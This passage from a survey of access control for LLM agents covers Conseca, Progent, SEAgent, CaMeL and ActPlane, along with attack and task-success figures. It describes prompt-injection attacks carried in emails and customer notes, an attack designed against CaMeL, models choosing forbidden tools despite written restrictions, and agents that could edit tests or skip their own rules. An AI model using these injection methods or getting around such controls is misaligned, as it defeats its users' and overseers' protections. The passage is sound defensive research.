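A system can observe the evidence for the rules in the last three rows, which make up 83 per cent of all the rules. A language that judges each request separately, such as Cedar, can handle rules about single events, but it needs the harness to handle rules about several events, which are in the last row. In 81 per cent of the repositories, there was at least one such rule.

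Of the 1,127 rules that a system can observe, only 26.4 per cent are self-contained and ready to enforce, because they name the exact commands or paths. Another 64.2 per cent depend on the project, because somebody has to find out, for example, which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4 per cent, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval, depend on the current task. Among rules about several events, 95 per cent depend on the project or the task. A library of ready-made rules could therefore cover only about a quarter of these projects' observable rules.

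Developers wrote these files to get good work from a cooperative model, so the rules are mostly about how to develop software. A bank's rules about payments would look different. Models extracted and labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

### Telling the model or enforcing the rule

An instruction file only works if the model follows it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this with three models and a registry of 507 tools, each tagged with a field such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 handwritten tasks, the agent was not allowed to use the most suitable tool.

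Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it received all the tools for both the permitted and the forbidden field. In the second, it received the same tools with a list of the permitted ones and an instruction to use no others. In the third, a proxy between the agent and the registry removed the forbidden tools, so the model received only the permitted ones.

| Model | No restriction | Restriction in the prompt | Proxy |
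|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures give the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. The zeros follow from the design, since the model had no forbidden tools to choose from. The proxy also checks each call in case the model names one anyway. A clear written restriction still failed in 4 to 37 per cent of tasks, which is the useful finding. Tasks that claimed special authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96 per cent of them without a restriction and in 22 per cent with one in the prompt.

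These rates probably overstate the problem for current agents. The experiment forced the models to call a tool every time, so they could not refuse. Two of the three models are small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the restriction. The tasks were fixed in advance, so they don't show what an attacker who adapted to each model could achieve.

In a separate test with legitimate requests, the models could choose not to call a tool. Moving the restriction from the prompt to the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9 to 82.1 per cent, lowered Qwen's from 60.7 to 48.6 per cent and left Claude's almost unchanged at about 19 per cent. The proxy did not refuse any authorised calls, so Uppala attributes the changes to the different lists of tools. The proxy typically took 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list.

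Uppala's proxy controls only which tools an agent may use. If it permits a refund tool, the agent can refund any amount to anyone. To limit the amount and the recipient, a policy has to check the call's arguments, and the right limits usually depend on the task.

### Conseca: a policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose having a language model write a new policy for every request. Their system, Conseca, gives this model the request, the tools' documentation and any context that the developer marks as trusted. In their prototype, the trusted context includes email addresses and the names of files and directories, but not the contents of emails or files, where an injection is more likely.

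For each operation, the model states whether the agent may use it at all, what the arguments must look like, and why. A draft for the sales agent could look like this:

```
query_table    allowed if   table matches ^orders$
                            operation matches ^select$
               reason       the task is to check the totals
delete_file    not allowed
               reason       the task does not involve deleting files
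```

Ordinary code then compares each proposed action with these patterns. The user can approve the policy before work starts, and an auditor can later check whether the reasons fit the rules.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, running each five times. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes.

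The security test was much smaller and used one planted email that asked the agent to forward certain messages. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy that forbade only deletion could not distinguish that task from the others. A test with one fixed email is weak evidence of how Conseca would handle attackers who adapt.

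Conseca has trouble when the right action depends on something the policy writer cannot read. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the model that writes the policy has to do so without reading that email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes the policy writer is safe. It adds that Conseca judges actions one at a time, so a manipulated agent could cause harm through a series of individually acceptable actions.

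### Progent: automatic changes can only narrow a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, with conditions on the arguments such as an exact value, a comparison or a regular expression. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It also returns the reason for a refusal so the agent can try something else.

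A model drafts the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update, without access to the tool's result. Only if it answers yes does a model read the result and draft a new policy. An SMT solver then compares the two policies, as Cedar's analyser does:

```
A(P)         the set of tool calls that policy P allows
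narrowing    A(new) ⊆ A(old)    Progent applies it automatically
expansion    any other change   somebody has to approve it
```

Suppose the sales agent's initial policy lets it edit any file in the repository and read the orders table. After the agent reads the script, the model might propose limiting edits to `build_report.py`. The solver finds no call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses, so the change takes effect. Adding the refunds table is an expansion, so Progent requires approval. If a customer's note leads the model to propose adding an email tool, that is also an expansion and requires approval.

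This makes a model's mistakes less dangerous. Even if injected text misleads the model, an automatic change cannot give the agent new permissions. Permissions beyond the initial policy require somebody's approval. At worst, an automatic change removes permissions the agent needs and stops the work.

The solver does not check whether the initial policy was right. A vague request can produce a policy that is too broad, and the agent can still misuse any call the policy allows.

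Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which also plants instructions in tool results. GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, Progent did better than six earlier defences, including one that selected tools for each task but ignored their arguments.

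In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so refused expansions did not contribute to the low attack rates. With updates turned off, the initial policy cut the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent, so it provided most of the protection. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. A typical user would probably do worse, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

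Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so Progent would ask for approval fairly rarely. The larger overhead is the two model calls it can add after each tool call. The main results come from the benchmarks' standard attacks, which were not tailored to Progent. Shi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that relied on user mistakes, and report that Progent still blocked a substantial share of the attempts.

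### AC4A: permissions on resources

Progent's conditions belong to particular tools, so a developer who wants to protect one calendar has to write a condition for every tool that can reach it. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the resource instead. Each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, and a permission combines a place in the hierarchy with an action:

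```
Year(2026)::Month(June)    read
```

This permission covers every day in June but not July, and it does not allow the agent to add events. The application supplies a function that lists the permissions each call needs. For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources, and AC4A hides the parts that the agent may not use. The same permission therefore works whether the agent calls the calendar's API or uses a browser.

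Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a noughts-and-crosses game and a flight booking. They did not run an attack benchmark, so the case studies show that the design works but not how much harm it prevents. They consider mistakes in linking calls to resources the most serious practical limitation of AC4A. If a function lists only January for a call that also reads part of February, AC4A checks permission only for January.

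### SEAgent: rules about paths

Progent evaluates each call without regard to earlier calls, except where they have changed the policy. SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, has rules about how information reached the call. It borrows the idea of central rules about labels from SELinux. Each tool has labels for the kind of thing it acts on, the action, its sensitivity, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. Agents and document databases have labels too. In the trials, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

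While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph. It adds an arrow from an agent to each tool it calls, and another back to the agent when the tool returns a result. Messages between agents also become arrows. A rule has three lines, which give the decision, a pattern to look for in the graph, and conditions on the labels:

```
Goal  deny
Path  tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule  A.integrity == "UNFILTERED" AND B.action == "WRITE"
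      AND B.sensitivity != "LOW"
```

The star matches whatever lies between the two tools. This rule stops an agent from using a sensitive write tool after it has read untrustworthy text, even if the text passed through another agent first. It can catch some confused deputy attacks that checking each call separately would miss.

The rule would also hinder the sales agent. The orders table contains customers' notes, so its output is untrustworthy. If the developer labels file editing as sensitive, the agent can no longer repair the script after querying the table. Ji and colleagues' version of the rule applies only to external sources. If the developer labels the company's database as local, the agent can work, but the rule no longer protects it against an injection in a customer's note.

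Unlike SELinux, SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches. Like any list of forbidden actions, it therefore fails to block harmful calls that no one wrote a rule for. When SEAgent prompts users, they can also choose to always allow a pattern, which creates a permanent rule, as "don't ask again" does in Claude Code.

Without a defence, 39.1 per cent of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool under its own model, reduced this to 0.8 per cent, and SEAgent reduced it to zero. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent. These were standard attacks that did not adapt to SEAgent's rules or labels.

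To measure task success, Ji and colleagues used another benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and no attacks:

| Tools needed | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks SEAgent flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected agent on these tasks. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory for longer conversations turned on, a task with one tool took 5.8 seconds, compared with 1.8 for the unprotected agent.

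Security and task success were measured on different benchmarks, so these results don't show how much work a policy would have to refuse to keep successful attacks at zero. AgentDojo includes tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads, such as paying a bill described in a file. A strict rule about paths might block many of these tasks, and the API-Bank results would not show it.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

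CaMeL tracks individual values, so one untrustworthy note does not have to affect everything the agent does afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL uses two models. A *planner* sees only the user's request, never the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. If the plan needs something from untrusted text, a *quarantined model* without access to tools extracts it, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable.

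Suppose the developer asks the sales agent to email the regional totals to the finance manager. The plan could be:

```
rows    = query_table("orders", ["region", "amount"])
totals  = sum_by_region(rows)
address = find_address(staff_directory, "finance manager")
send_email(to=address, body=totals)
```

The interpreter attaches two labels to every value, for its sources and for the people who may read it:

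```
value      sources            readers
totals     orders table       sales and finance staff
address    staff directory    all staff
```

Before the email tool runs, a policy receives the call, its arguments and their labels. It can require that the address came from the staff directory and that its owner is allowed to read the totals. A valid address from a customer's note would fail that check. Rajani and colleagues proposed nearly the same remedy for confused deputies, and AgentCap has a simpler version.

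Christodorescu and colleagues value this approach because the plan is a program, which supplies the layer that agents otherwise lack. Software can analyse it before it runs and check whether it fits the user's request. They note that this assumes tools with clear meanings. A plan that passes a string to a shell would still have the semantic gap.

The planner also has to write code that handles a tool's result before any result exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that the planner needs a description of each tool's output format. The paper added these descriptions to two benchmarks and describes this as a modest, one-time job. Writing the code in advance would be harder for the sales agent, because the right repair depends on what is wrong with the script, which the planner cannot learn from the developer's request.

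According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with similar task success. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, a defence that derives rules from the task and can revise them. Across five models, between 0 and 6.4 per cent of AgentDojo's standard attacks and between 0 and 4.4 per cent of newly generated ones succeeded against the two defences. By comparison, 50.4 per cent of standard attacks and 34.7 per cent of generated ones succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash.

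The protection therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording of the standard attacks. But when there was no attack, the protected agents completed between 26 and 67 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63 per cent without protection.

Ji and colleagues designed an attack specifically for CaMeL. In their scenario, a homeowner asks the agent to give a relative access to the front door, using an identity number from a recent message. An attacker who controlled part of the message got the agent to use a different number, so it followed its original plan but granted access to someone else. A stricter policy about sources could have blocked the call, but would also have blocked the homeowner's legitimate request, because the right number came from a message too.

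### ActPlane: kernel rules that agents can add to

CaMeL, SEAgent and Progent all check tool calls, so they have no control over a program once it has started. ActPlane puts the rules in the kernel. In roughly its notation, two rules for the sales agent could be:

```
source AGENT     = exec "sales-harness"
source INVENTORY = file "/srv/inventory/**"

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
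  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest before committing."

rule keep-inventory-here:
  block connect "**"
  if INVENTORY
  because "Inventory data must stay on this machine."
```

The opening lines define labels. ActPlane gives the `AGENT` label to the harness and every process it starts, and the `INVENTORY` label to the inventory files. It can block an operation before it runs, kill the process that attempted it, or just notify the agent. It also sends the agent the reason written at the end as an explanation.

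The first rule enforces "only after the tests pass", which SELinux, seccomp and Landlock could not express. It requires the tests to have passed since the last change to a Python file. An agent that can edit the tests can still influence the result.

Labels spread as data moves. A process that reads an inventory file acquires the file's label and passes it to any file it writes. In the repeated upload that Sistla and colleagues describe, the report therefore gains the inventory's label. The kernel can then allow the first upload and refuse the second, which SELinux could not do. But labels accumulate, so a long session can become too restricted to continue.

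Agents can write rules themselves, because they can read the project and find out which command runs the tests. Each agent has a *domain*, which covers its processes and inherits every rule from the domain above it:

```
policy(domain) = policy(parent) + rules added here
```

An agent can add rules to its own domain but cannot remove or weaken inherited ones, and the kernel checks every addition. The check also rejects any addition that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule. As with Landlock and Progent's automatic changes, additions can only reduce what the agent may do. Zheng and colleagues claim stronger assurance for rules loaded before the agent starts, because these hold even if the agent turns hostile. Rules the agent writes later help only if it is trying to behave, since a hostile agent would leave them out.

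A model seems able to write these rules cheaply. Of the 1,361 rules in the repositories, 607 concern events that the kernel can check. A Codex agent with GPT-5.5 translated all 607 into rules that compiled, at an average cost of about 3 cents each. A rule that compiles can still be wrong, and people checked only a sample of 100. Two-thirds of the translated clauses only notify the agent and do not stop it.

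For the main trial, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of these rules and had a model write five short work sessions for each, 190 in all. In each set, two sessions followed the rule and three broke it, whether directly, through a script, or through another file that looked harmless. The tested agent then had up to five more steps to correct itself, and a model judged the outcome.

| Protection | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly stopped, of 76 |
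|---|---|---|---|
| A model that checks each call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Regular expressions on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which labels data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's advantage came mainly from violations in scripts and other files, where the checks on tool calls either missed almost everything or did much worse than ActPlane. It still came first, with 77.4 per cent, when the experiment used a different model.

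The explanations mattered as much as the position of the check. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of violations with or without them. After a detection, the agent corrected itself 97.7 per cent of the time if it received an explanation, but 31.4 per cent if it received only a refusal. Explanations also raised the number of compliant sessions wrongly stopped from 1 to 18, which was nearly a quarter of all compliant sessions. Agents seem to obey a mistaken rule more readily when it comes with a reason. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 errors to rules that the model had written too broadly.

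After the model saw evidence of the violations it had missed and revised its rules once, detection rose from 77.2 to 94.7 per cent. The model revised the rules using the same sessions on which they were tested, so this shows that bad rules can be repaired but not how well the new ones would work on other sessions.

A second trial used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 office and personal tasks that require something unsafe, such as leaking credentials. A model wrote a policy for each task from its description, and Zheng and colleagues loaded the policy before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it. The result probably overstates how well the model writes policies, because the description it read included the unsafe request and would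 not include an injection that arrived halfway through a task.

ActPlane also seemed to help with ordinary coding work. On 21 tasks from the coding benchmark OctoBench, the score for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points. Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they were the only ones of the benchmark's 217 that contained rules the kernel could enforce.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9 per cent. The largest slowdown was 8.4 per cent, when building the Linux kernel with 100 rules. None of the rules took effect during these tests, so the figures don't include the time needed to handle a violation.

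No attacker in these trials studied ActPlane and adapted to it. A rule about `git` doesn't cover another program that does the same job, although rules about files and connections still apply to that program. The kernel has no information about what happens inside a remote service, and some of the 28 unsafe actions ActPlane missed in OpenAgentSafety happened there. The database role and the harness's checks would still have to protect the orders table.

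### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the attack rates above come from AgentDojo, whose design affects its results. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that AgentDojo's injections sometimes overwrite information that the task needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's details. No agent could complete that task, however good its defence, so scores for task success under attack can be too low.

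A low attack rate can also hide excessive permissions. Zhou and Zhang point out that a benchmark records what the agent did, while access control also has to limit what it could have done. They state the requirement roughly like this:

```
effects that the controls allow  ⊆  effects that the approved policy permits
```

In one example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this permission correctly. But the system then issues the agent a credential that lets it send any email. The mail service checks the credential properly, and the agent sends the summary to Alice. A benchmark would count this as a success with no violation, even though the credential would have let the agent send anything to anyone.

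The same could happen with the sales agent. One policy might let it read only the orders table, and another every table in the database. If all the benchmark's attacks try to send email, and both policies forbid email, the policies get the same score.

Zhou and Zhang propose benchmarks that state exactly what each task permits, record every effect, and count the permissions the agent never used. The benchmarks should also change conditions mid-task, for example by withdrawing an approval or letting a request time out, because a smooth run doesn't expose mistakes in handling these events. They should accept any plan that stays within the permitted effects, since an agent can often do the same job in several ways.

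A solver can already do part of this work for policies in Cedar or Progent, without running the agent, by looking for a call that the policy allows but the stated permission does not. The comparison is only as accurate as the description of each call's effects. No complete description exists for `pytest tests/`, so a tester would have to compare the stated permission with the limits of the sandbox the tests run in.
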